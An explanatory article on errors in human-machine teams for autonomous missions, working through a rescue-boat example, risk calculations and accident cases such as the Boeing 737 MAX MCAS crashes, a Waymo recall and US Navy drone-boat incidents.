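# Human-machine teams in autonomous missions: design errors, implementation bugs, training deficiencies and how to assure against each

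## What a human-machine team is and what counts as an error

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines that depend on each other's actions to complete one task, and in which the people leave some decisions to the machine. Researchers have tried such teams on jobs such as assembling a table and following an underwater pipe. Many of these jobs are autonomous missions, which are bounded tasks in the physical world where a machine chooses some of its actions without a command for each. The machine may make some of these choices using machine learning, in which engineers derive the software's behaviour from examples instead of writing rules.

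An autonomous mission can go wrong because the design is unsafe, the code departs from the design, engineers trained the machine badly, or an organisation trained its people badly. These causes are worth separating because evidence that rules out one often has no bearing on the others. For example, proof that a program matches its design does not show that the design is safe.

In an invented example, an uncrewed boat searches open water for a swimmer and picks the swimmer up. One operator ashore watches on a screen, and a crewed helicopter flies overhead. The boat, which has no faults at this stage, travels at 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h), detects a swimmer at 90 metres and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, so 144 / 3 = 48 metres, and stopping takes 8 seconds. That leaves 42 metres, or 3.5 seconds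 at full speed, for everything that has to happen between detection and the start of braking. If braking starts one second later than that, the boat is still moving at 6 metres per second when it reaches the swimmer.

### Remote control, supervision, autonomy and teamwork

Steering the boat with a joystick is remote control, or teleoperation. The boat only carries out the operator's commands, so it keeps going if the operator overlooks the swimmer.

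In the glossary of *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, supervisory control means that the operator sets the goals, monitors whether things are going normally and intervenes when they are not, while automation does the steering. On-the-loop control, a separate entry, covers machines that work so fast, or on so much at once, that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens. The person can still switch the automation off or change its behaviour from outside. With full autonomy, the machine completes the mission without any human input.

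Autonomy comes in degrees and describes what the machine can do, not who is in charge. The National Academies use "automation" for a device that performs functions without continuous input from an operator, and "autonomy" for capabilities that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. A device that holds the boat on a compass heading is automation, while software that works out how to reach a swimmer among floating wreckage, in an arrangement its designers never anticipated, has some autonomy. A highly autonomous machine can still work closely with people. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, rates human-autonomy teaming high on both autonomy and human involvement, and "autonomous systems" high on autonomy but low on human involvement.

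People and machines form a team when they depend on each other. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) define a party as dependent when it lacks some capacity it needs to do an activity competently. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties manage such dependencies in a joint activity. Some of these relationships are hard, meaning the job cannot proceed without them. For example, the operator cannot lift anyone out of the sea from a desk ashore. Others are soft, meaning they only make the job go better, as when the helicopter crew mentions that the swimmer is drifting towards rocks. Johnson and colleagues object to the older habit of dividing a job into parts and allocating each to a person or a machine, because which of them suits a part can change with time and situation, and because the allocation leaves out the coordination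 between parts.

They derive three requirements from this, and each applies to the people as well as to the machine:

- Observability: each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it has learned about the task and surroundings, available to the others, and can interpret their signals. The operator's screen shows that the boat has detected a person, and where.
- Predictability: each party's actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they plan their own. The helicopter pilot can tell which side the boat will approach from.
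- Directability: each party can influence what the others do, by command or by something milder, such as a warning. The operator can order a stop, and a signal from the boat can send the helicopter to look at a patch of water.

To show what happens without them, Johnson and colleagues reread a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which scientists worked in a desert through a robot. The scientists could not watch the robot execute their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They puzzled over why it had made certain decisions, and they had no authority over some of its actions.

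Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, use two properties instead of three, observability and directability. They count what the machine will do next among the things a user must be able to see. Johnson and colleagues want enough of each property to support the relationships the designer has chosen, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) still treated how much is enough for a given task as an open research question, and the question seems unlikely to have one general answer.

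Sources also disagree about whether people must feel that they are in a team. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) requires that human operators perceive and accept the machine as a full member. The National Academies require only that an AI system take on a role and be able to function interdependently. They add that "teammate" implies neither likeness to humans nor any loss of human control, and point out that people and animals make good teams. The second view seems better for questions of safety, because an operator who thinks of the boat as a mere gadget still depends on its brakes.

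### Eleven missions and the people in them

Real projects vary widely. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Marie Farrell and three co-organisers held in June 2024, compares eleven case studies. The table below summarises its account of what people do in each and where machine learning is used.

| Mission | What people do | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
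| Grasping debris in orbit | Mainly engineer the system | Not central |
| Drone inspecting a mine | Oversee from outside the danger area | Not central |
| Triage in an emergency department | Clinician makes the final decision | Not central |
| Robots in a simulated warehouse | Appear as someone the robots must keep away from | Not central |
| Underwater vehicle following a pipe or cable | Supervise the mission | Neural networks interpret sonar |
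| Automated driving | Share the road | Not central |
| Robot assistant in a home | Define behaviours, live alongside the robot | Not central |
| Robot handing over table legs | Take part directly | Not central |
| Drone fighting a fire on a building | Supervise | Visual and thermal perception |
| Robot inspecting a nuclear site | Set goals, answer for safety | Limited by the sector's requirements |
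| French Army challenge with several robots | Coordinate the robots from a vehicle | Not central |

Not all of these are teams in the sense above. Nobody shares the task with the debris grasper while it works, and the other road users in the driving case are people to avoid hitting rather than teammates. The triage system is a borderline case, because it suggests diagnoses and a clinician decides. The rescue boat most resembles the underwater vehicle and the fire-fighting drone, which combine learned perception with a human supervisor.

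Machine learning is a main ingredient in only three of the eleven cases. Specialists in verification and robotics picked these projects to drive their own discussion, so the count doesn't measure industry at large. One sub-group also scored case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, which the report calls a subjective assessment. Environmental change was moderate in all of them, but the scores for how quickly a person would have to take over ranged from 1 or 2 up to 5, so "a human supervises" can describe very different jobs.

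### From a camera frame to the throttle

A camera frame reaches the boat's computer as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Perception turns the grid into a description of the scene, such as a person 90 metres ahead, slightly to the left and drifting slowly. The software stores this description in a world model, a continually updated record of what is where. Planning generates courses of action that fit the record and estimates how each would turn out. The boat could brake and stop short, circle and approach from the other side, or hold its position while the helicopter takes a closer look. Decision selects one of these courses. It also determines when to switch from searching to rescuing and whether to ask the operator first. Control converts the selected course into throttle and rudder settings and keeps correcting them against measurements. If the plan is to brake at 1.5 metres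 per second squared, the speed should be 10.5 metres per second after one second and 9 after two. When the measured speed is higher, the controller brakes harder.

Engineers divide autonomous systems into stages differently across projects. The underwater vehicle in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* has sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation, but no separate decision stage. In every version, though, each stage works from the output of the stage before it. If perception misses a swimmer and reports open water ahead, the planner can't plan a route around the swimmer.

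Machine learning can be used at any stage. It suits perception best, because nobody can write satisfactory rules for recognizing a head among waves. In planning, a learned component might predict the swimmer's drift. Decision can follow hand-written rules or a learned policy (explained below). Control commonly uses feedback equations, though engineers also build neural-network controllers, and researchers are working on verifying them. The workshop report describes the choice between rules and learning as a compromise, because rule-based approaches are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better.

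A model, in machine learning, is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters, often millions of them. Write it f(x; θ), where x is a camera frame, θ stands for all the parameters, and the output is a probability that the frame shows a person. Training is the search for good values of θ. Engineers collect N frames and people label each one, y = 1 for a person and y = 0 for none. A loss function ℓ measures how far an output lies from its label, and an optimisation program adjusts θ to make the average loss small:

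(1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

For a frame that does show a person, one common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while an output of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The program adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this perhaps millions of times. Engineers then test the model on frames they held back from training, and usually freeze the parameters before installing it on the boat.

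Nobody specifies what a swimmer looks like in this procedure. The optimisation relies only on the labelled frames, which makes the result harder to check. The workshop report calls for new languages for specifying correct perception, and expects some of the claims to be probabilistic, stating how often perception is reliable, at least on data that resemble the training data.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Engineers can write one by hand, such as "If there is a person within 90 metres, brake", or train one by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy's parameters to favour the actions that earned more. For the boat, the reward might add points for reaching the swimmer and subtract points for moving fast nearby. Training pushes the reward up even if the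 reward doesn't match what the engineers wanted.

### Fault, error, failure, hazard and risk

People use "failure", "error" and "fault" interchangeably in conversation, but *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines them separately. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which means that somebody has to judge what the cause was.

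A hairline crack in the seal of the boat's camera housing is a fault, and on a calm day it is dormant. When spray gets in and fogs the lens, the fault becomes active, and the world model records open water where a swimmer is floating. That false record is the error. If the boat then keeps going when it should brake, it has failed. Many errors don't lead to failure, and this one won't if the helicopter crew calls for a stop in time. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* extends the chain, so that one system's failure can become a fault in the next. For the planner, the camera's failure to deliver a clear picture is an external fault.

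According to Avizienis and colleagues, a service can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A boat that fully meets its specification can therefore still fail.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm in some foreseeable conditions. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a set of teaching slides on a hazard analysis method, defines it more strictly as a state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. The boat travelling at 12 metres per second with a fogged lens is in a hazardous state even if the water ahead is empty. A boat with no broken parts is also in a hazardous state whenever a person in its path is closer than its stopping distance.

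The workshop report defines risk as the severity of a potential failure multiplied by its probability. Slowing the boat mainly reduces the severity of a collision, and a better seal reduces the probability of failure. Under this definition, a 1 in 100 chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hundred deaths carry the same risk, though few people would treat them alike.

### Verification and validation

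Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification meets the real need. Engineers also speak of "validating" an implementation when they test it. Confidence in a system requires both checks, and so does a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

Verification requires a specification, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a common pattern in which the system guarantees some properties while assuming others. The boat's specification might assume detection at 90 metres and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, and guarantee that the boat starts to brake within 3.5 seconds and travels no farther than the swimmer's position. The boat would travel up to 42 metres before braking and 48 metres while braking, for a total of 90. An engineer could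 verify that the software meets this specification, but the specification would fail validation because it allows the boat to stop with its bow against the swimmer's head.

### Four sources of error

All four sources are faults in the vocabulary of Avizienis and colleagues, including the one that everybody calls an error.

- Design error: the system does what its designers specified, and what they specified is unsafe or incomplete.
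- Implementation bug: the code, the configuration or the deployed model computes something other than what the design or the trained model called for.
- Model training deficiency: the learned function is wrong on inputs that its engineers meant it to handle, because of its data, labels, objective or training procedure.
- Operator training deficiency: a person lacks knowledge or skill that the design assumes.

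In this list, "training" covers two unrelated processes, adjusting a model's parameters and giving an operator instruction and practice. Operator practice in a simulator does not change the swimmer detector's parameters. But when engineers retrain the detector, the boat may start to react at different distances or to different objects, and what the operator learned last year about how it behaves may no longer hold.

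## Why errors in these missions can kill

A design error, a bug or a training deficiency need not hurt anyone. The argument that such errors can kill in autonomous missions has five premises:

1. The machine moves with enough energy to injure people nearby, or somebody's survival depends on it doing its job.
2. A learned function can fail on inputs that nobody listed, and give no sign that it is failing.
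3. The time left for a person to step in is often shorter than the time a person needs.
4. Many machines run the same model, so one flaw repeats.
5. At sea, in space or in combat, there may be no safe state to stop in.

Only the first condition is necessary for an error to kill, because a machine that can't hurt anyone and that nobody relies on won't kill, however badly its engineers built it. The other conditions make deaths more likely or more numerous, and each is absent from some missions.

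### Energy near people, or people who depend on the machine

Suppose the invented rescue boat weighs 2 tonnes. At 12 metres per second, its kinetic energy (half its mass times the square of its speed) is 144 kilojoules, about the same as a one-tonne car at 61 km/h. At 1 metre per second, the boat has 1 kilojoule. A swimmer would probably survive being bumped at that speed, but might not survive being hit by the propeller.

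On 23 June 2025, an uncrewed US Navy vessel under tow in a Californian harbour reportedly accelerated after an inadvertent command. It capsized a support boat and threw the captain into the water, according to *Incident 1561* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of accidents involving AI. The captain declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy stopped the test early and asked the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol for help.

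People can also die because a machine does too little. If the rescue boat loses power a kilometre from the swimmer, the swimmer may drown.

An error is unlikely to kill anyone when a slow, light robot hands table legs to a person, or when an underwater vehicle follows a pipe with nobody nearby. The likely result is a bruise in the first case and a lost vehicle in the second.

### Failures that nobody listed

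In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, driving straight on in a turn lane, when a driverless Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. Shepardson (2024), in *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error*, reports that the software could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. Tow trucks and pickups are both common enough that a test engineer would list either, but people tend to think of a combination like this only afterwards.

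Ten yes-or-no facts about a scene at sea (such as fog, glare or a life jacket) allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible scenes, which a team could test in 17 hours at one a minute. Thirty such facts allow more than a billion scenes, which would take about 2,000 years. Teams usually test a random sample instead, but Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that this won't work here because nobody is likely to know how often each combination will occur in use. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops, point out that the surroundings may also change abruptly and may include adversaries.

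A swimmer detector can also fail without any sign that it has failed. Software can easily detect a cut camera cable because no picture arrives. But a swimmer detector outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every frame, whether or not it has learned anything useful about frames of that kind. If it gives 0.02 to a swimmer covered in foam, nothing in that output distinguishes the swimmer from open water.

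Sparrow and colleagues accept that some machines avoid these problems. Anti-lock brakes compare a well-understood sensor reading with a threshold, and ordinary testing covers them. Hand-written software can also fail silently on an unlisted input. Learned perception is more vulnerable because it processes so many numbers at once and has no written definition of what a swimmer looks like.

### Three and a half seconds

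At full speed, the rescue boat has 3.5 seconds between detecting a swimmer 90 metres away and having to brake, and recognition and decision have to share them. In general, with detection distance d, speed v and braking rate a, the time left before braking must start is

t = d/v − v/(2a)

Speed hurts twice in this formula, because the boat covers the distance sooner and also needs more of it to stop.

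| Speed | Stopping distance | Time left before braking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 5 m | 21.2 s |
| 8 m/s | 21 m | 8.6 s |
| 12 m/s | 48 m | 3.5 s |
| 16 m/s | 85 m | 0.3 s |

The operator ashore gets only part of the 3.5 seconds. If the software takes 0.3 seconds to confirm a detection over several frames, the alert takes 0.4 seconds to reach the screen, and the stop command takes 0.4 seconds to reach the engine, the operator has 2.4 seconds left. If the boat should stop 6 metres short of the swimmer instead of at the swimmer's head, that falls to 1.9 seconds. In that time the operator has to look at the alert, see that it shows a person and not a buoy, decide, and press the button. An operator already looking at the right part of the screen might manage it, but one watching another screen probably won't, though people's actual response times have to be measured (see "What a human supervisor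 can and cannot catch"). If recognition and decision together take 5 seconds, the boat hits the swimmer at about 7 metres per second.

Late detection uses up the same time. Every 12 metres of lost detection distance takes away one second, so a boat that detects the swimmer at 60 metres has one second left to do everything.

The boat should brake by itself as soon as it detects someone. The shortage of time is a good reason to let machines act alone in some emergencies, as automatic ground-collision avoidance does in fighter aircraft. But if the boat does this, the operator matters mainly when detection has failed. No alert appears in that case, so the operator has to spot the swimmer unaided, on video from the same camera. Handing over control can also go wrong. Topcu and colleagues list coordination between a system and its operator as an additional source of failure.

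At 4 metres per second, an attentive operator has 21 seconds, which is probably enough. Many missions have phases like this. A person choosing which patch of sea to search next, for example, may have minutes.

### One model on many machines

Several minutes after the collision in Phoenix, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, which was still being towed. According to the recall report on the website of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries, and the situation was exceptionally rare. Because both cars ran the same software, they could be expected to make the same rare mistake about the same truck, which two unrelated drivers would be unlikely to do within minutes of each other.

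When boats in a fleet share a detection model, they are less reliable as backups for each other. Suppose each boat misses one swimmer in a hundred. If two boats with independent detectors pass the same swimmer, both miss in 1 case in 10,000. If both run the same model and get much the same view, both may miss in nearly 1 case in 100. Sharing a model doesn't by itself raise the average number of failures, but it makes them more likely to happen together. Sparrow and colleagues warn of simultaneous failures across a whole military force.

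Many machines can fail at once because of a shared cause other than a model. Almost 90 of about a thousand drones fell into Darling Harbour during a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026, and ScienceAlert reports that radio interference was blamed. The drones injured nobody.

Repairs spread across a fleet in the same way as flaws. Waymo had updated the software in all 444 recalled cars by the end of January 2024, according to Shepardson. Retraining 444 human drivers would probably have taken longer. A one-off machine, such as a spacecraft built to grasp a single piece of debris, has no fleet through which a flaw could spread.

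### Nowhere safe to stop

A factory robot that detects a problem can usually stop, but a drone boat that stops can become an obstacle, even though many engineers would choose stopping as the safe response. In a US naval test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the incident.

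Stopping is worse in the air, because an aircraft that stops flying falls. In orbit, a spacecraft that shuts down its thrusters beside a piece of debris keeps any drift it had, possibly towards the debris. In combat, a stationary boat is an easier target. If the rescue boat stops because its software cannot identify an object, it avoids hitting the swimmer but leaves them in the water.

Many missions do have a safe stop. The robot with the table leg can stand still, as long as it keeps hold of the leg. The same boat may be able to stop safely on a calm day in an empty bay but not in a shipping lane at night, so whether a safe stop exists depends on the operating conditions as much as on the machine.

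### Risk as a product

The premises say that an error can kill, but not how often. For that, it helps to split the risk of a mission into four factors:

risk = E × F × N × S

E is exposure, the number of occasions per mission when someone's safety depends on the machine. F is the probability that the machine fails on such an occasion. N is the probability that, after a failure, nobody and nothing recovers the situation in time. S is severity, here the average number of deaths per unrecovered failure.

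In an invented example, the boat approaches a person twice per mission, 1 approach in 1,000 fails, 60% of failures are not recovered (N = 0.6), and each unrecovered failure causes 0.3 deaths on average (S = 0.3). That gives 2 × 0.001 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.00036 deaths per mission, or about one death in 2,800 missions. If the boat approaches at 6 metres per second, the operator has 13 seconds instead of 3.5. N might then fall to 0.1 and S to 0.05, which gives one death in 100,000 missions. But a slower boat also reaches the swimmer later, and the calculation ignores that unless "failure" includes arriving too late.

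Multiplying averages can mislead, because the factors may rise and fall together. Fog makes the detector miss more swimmers and also stops the operator from seeing them. Suppose half of the approaches take place in fog, where F is 0.0018 and N is 1, and half in clear weather, where F is 0.0002 and N is 0.2. The averages of F and N are 0.001 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.0006, but the true average of F × N is 0.00092, about 50% higher. N has to be the chance of no recovery given that the machine has just failed, which on this boat is 92%, not 60%.

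Perception mostly changes F, since a missed swimmer is a failure. Late detection also changes N by leaving the operator less time. Planning changes E by keeping routes away from people, and S by setting the approach speed. It can also lower N by leaving a margin for someone to step in. Decision-making changes E when the software chooses whether to approach or leave the pick-up to the helicopter, and N when it chooses how early to ask the operator.

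A bad plan or a bad choice can also be the failure counted in F. Sparrow and colleagues add that an outside observer can't tell from a wrong response whether perception, reasoning or the final selection went wrong, so engineers who know only the total risk may not know which part to improve.

### The drone boat off Oman

The best reason to send the machine anyway is that the alternative may be to send people. Early on 9 June 2026, local time, a US Army Apache helicopter with a crew of two went down in the sea near Oman. President Trump said Iran had shot it down, while the military said it was still investigating. About two hours later, a Navy drone boat picked up the two soldiers and carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard. Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026) reports that they were in stable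 condition.

The boat was a Corsair, a 24-foot vessel from the Texas company Saronic, which advertises a top speed of more than 35 knots (18 metres per second). According to The Maritime Executive's *USV Rescues Two U.S. Army Helicopter Pilots Who Were Shot Down*, using the boat meant fewer service members were within Iranian range. That would be a benefit even if the boat were somewhat clumsier than a crewed helicopter.

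People still did much of the work in this rescue. Commanders chose the boat for its proximity and capability, a military spokesman said in MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* reports that, according to what military officials told US media, an operator piloted it remotely. A helicopter crew hoisted the soldiers. It is less clear how much the boat's software contributed. DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026) says only that the boat's sensors "likely helped" to locate the soldiers. TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* relays the manufacturer's claim that this type of boat can carry out missions with minimal human interaction, but that doesn't show how much autonomy it used that night. If the operator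 steered throughout, the boat was remotely controlled rather than autonomous, and the rescue is good evidence for using boats without rescuers aboard but little evidence for letting software make the decisions.

The benefit is limited because a drone brings no medics for the badly injured and no troops to secure the area (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Stars and Stripes also reports that Ukrainian forces use armoured robotic vehicles to fetch wounded soldiers from places where drones overhead make a crewed rescue extremely dangerous. The alternative there may be no rescue, so even a fairly unreliable robot could save lives. Excessive caution can therefore also do harm, and Topcu and colleagues count the lost benefits of delayed technology among the harms of poor assurance.

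### The same mission without the machine

Two months earlier, people had carried out a far more dangerous rescue. After Iranian forces shot down an F-15E fighter over Iran on 3 April 2026, 21 aircraft flew in under fire and recovered the pilot. A second operation, with 155 aircraft, recovered the other crew member, according to the Pentagon news service's *Trump, Hegseth, Caine laud successful rescue of downed Airmen in Iran* (Olay, 2026). Trump said that nobody in the first wave was injured, but US officials said in 6abc's *How the rescue of the 2nd F-15E airman in Iran unfolded* that some helicopter crew members were injured and that an A-10 attack aircraft crashed after its pilot ejected. Two large transport planes got stuck in sand, and Al-Monitor (2026) mentions reports that they were destroyed.

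The fair comparison for the Corsair's quiet pick-up off Oman is a crewed helicopter or boat sent to the same two soldiers, in the same water, on the same night. Comparing it with the operation in Iran doesn't show that drones are safer, because one of the airmen there was injured and hiding in mountains, with thousands of people looking for him, and no boat could have reached him.

The comparison also has to include everyone at risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a helicopter has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost with its crew of four, and that each of the two soldiers in the water has a 2% chance of dying during a helicopter rescue. The expected number of deaths is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If each soldier has a 3.5% chance of dying in a drone-boat rescue, the figure is 0.07. The boat is then the better choice overall, although the soldiers themselves would be safer with the helicopter. Without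 an enemy nearby, and ignoring other flying accidents, the helicopter's figure drops to 0.04, which makes it the better choice by a wide margin even though neither machine has changed.

A risk estimate for one job also does not apply when the same machine is used for another. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026, US forces used three Corsairs as one-way attack drones against the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas. A record of gentle pick-ups would be of little help in judging how dangerous that mission was to bystanders.

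Accident counts need a denominator for the same reason. If drone boats have 2 collisions in 10,000 missions and crewed boats have 5 in 100,000, the crewed boats have more collisions but a quarter of the collision rate. We can't calculate a rate from the 2025 accidents off California without knowing how many hours the boats ran, and the same goes for the injuries involving the V-BAT drone (see "Deciding which kind of error caused an accident"). Successes need a denominator too, because a boat that fails in half of all rescues still has an even chance of succeeding in its first.

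The denominator of an accident rate must also reflect exposure to the danger. TWZ gives Saronic's figure of more than 100,000 nautical miles for the Corsair type, but presumably nobody was in the water for most of that distance. For a rescue boat, the number of approaches to a person would be more useful, with separate figures for fog, darkness and rough seas. Without those separate figures, a drone fleet that stays in port during storms will look safer than lifeboat crews who go out in them.

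## Design errors

A design error lies in what the designers specified or failed to specify. Suppose the specification for an autonomous rescue boat has no rule for losing the satellite position signal, and a programmer makes the boat keep its last speed when that happens. If the boat hits someone as a result, the cause is still a design error, because the code doesn't contradict the specification.

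In human-machine teams, design errors mostly take these forms:

- A requirement is missing or wrong. The boat has a rule for approaching a swimmer but none for a second swimmer who is in the way. Similarly, the software of the test car in the 2018 Tempe collision made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk (see "Deciding which kind of error caused an accident").
- The wrong team member has a task. If every emergency stop needs the operator's command, the boat depends on a person who has about two seconds. If the software chooses which of two swimmers to rescue first, it may ignore a helicopter crew who can see that one of them is face down.
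- The architecture is unsafe, meaning that the parts and their connections let one fault do too much. When the operator watches video from the same camera that feeds the swimmer detector, a fogged lens blinds both.
- The interface hides the machine's mode.

A mode is a setting that changes how the machine responds to the same command. Suppose the Hold button makes a boat keep its heading in search mode and its position in rescue mode. During a rescue, the software stops detecting the swimmer and returns to search mode, but the screen does not change. The operator presses Hold to stop the boat, and it continues in a straight line at 12 metres per second. Acting on a wrong belief about which mode the machine is in is called mode confusion. If the screen had shown the mode clearly but nobody had taught the operator what it meant, the same accident would point to a training deficiency.

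### Why testing against the specification can't find them

A specification contains a design error if it allows behaviour that leads to harm. Testing against the specification doesn't detect this kind of error, because it only looks for behaviour the specification doesn't allow. Passing a thousand more tests makes it more likely that the finished system meets its specification, but the specification still allows the same harmful behaviour.

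For example, a tester with a stopwatch will pass the boat if it starts braking within 3.5 seconds, even if it then stops against the swimmer's head. A tester with a floating dummy may notice the bow touching it, but judging the boat by a need that the specification left out is validation. Realistic trials can expose design errors if they include the dangerous situation and somebody looks for problems that the pass criteria don't cover. Adding a runtime monitor doesn't remove the problem, because its specification can be flawed too (see "Runtime monitors and fallback behaviour").

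### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control software function that contained no machine learning. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing's tests showed that the engines tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). If this angle gets too large, the aircraft stalls. Boeing added MCAS to counter this pitch-up.

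*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. MCAS activated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. It then moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

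The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS responded as its designers had specified for a steep angle. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

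KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, connects the single sensor to a hazard rating. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", so it didn't have to do a fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it, or a failure modes analysis, which works forwards from each component's failure. Only the two higher ratings, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", required either. According to KNKT, a failure modes analysis could have identified the dependence on one sensor.

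KNKT considers that the rating should have been "hazardous". That rating requires sensors with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of failing, which generally means using two. Boeing had counted 25 false stall warnings, mostly from failures of these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. A single sensor was therefore at best close to the limit.

The "major" rating depended on assumptions about the pilots. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and trim the aircraft back to balanced flight. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.81 degrees in three seconds, but a full movement of 2.5 degrees took about nine. On the Lion Air flight, the captain reacted to the first activation in less than two seconds by pulling the control column, which didn't stop MCAS.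 He used the trim switches only after the stabilizer had moved for ten seconds. Near the end, the force on the column reached 103 pounds, while the certification rules allow 75 for short periods with both hands.

Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The NTSB found that Boeing didn't simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this movement, so the test pilots got none of the other warnings the reading would set off. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The two investigations give different impressions of how far the tests went. The NTSB mentions a further simulator evaluation after Boeing revised MCAS in 2016, while KNKT states that no simulator test for the hazard assessment reached the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers and test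 pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each push.

The pilots' training alone does not explain the crashes. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew survived the same fault by switching off the electric trim, but they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, and the manuals and training didn't mention MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA expanded the emergency procedure. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The switches were apparently back on half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

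Training and maintenance also mattered. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing was the catalyst for a disaster that also needed the other factors. The design still deserves most of the attention because it relied on pilots to respond quickly and correctly to a function they didn't know existed. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes the crashes as a tug-of-war between pilots and machine that the system could not detect or resolve.

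The repair also points to a design error. According to Boeing, MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, activates once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can overcome with the column. Each of these changes alters what MCAS is supposed to do, whereas a bug fix would have made the software do what it was already supposed to do. The aircraft also had a bug, a missing alert (see "Implementation bugs").

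### Two drone-boat accidents off California

Investigators have published far less about the two US Navy accidents of 2025. In June, a towed boat capsized its support boat, and in July, a drone boat ran into a stalled one. Before the June accident, a person had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

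Video shows the collision, and Reuters checked the footage against the landscape and the identification number on one hull. Reuters names the builders as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive identified the boats by sight as a stalled Saronic Corsair and a moving BlackSea boat. The account of the towing accident comes from unnamed people, of whom Reuters cites four.

The causes are much less certain. In the Reuters report, carried by TRT World, one anonymous person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The AI Incident Database gives the same explanation for the towing accident, but its entry lists only one news report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Two unnamed people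 also told Reuters that the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause may suggest where officials suspected a problem, but it doesn't establish a cause.

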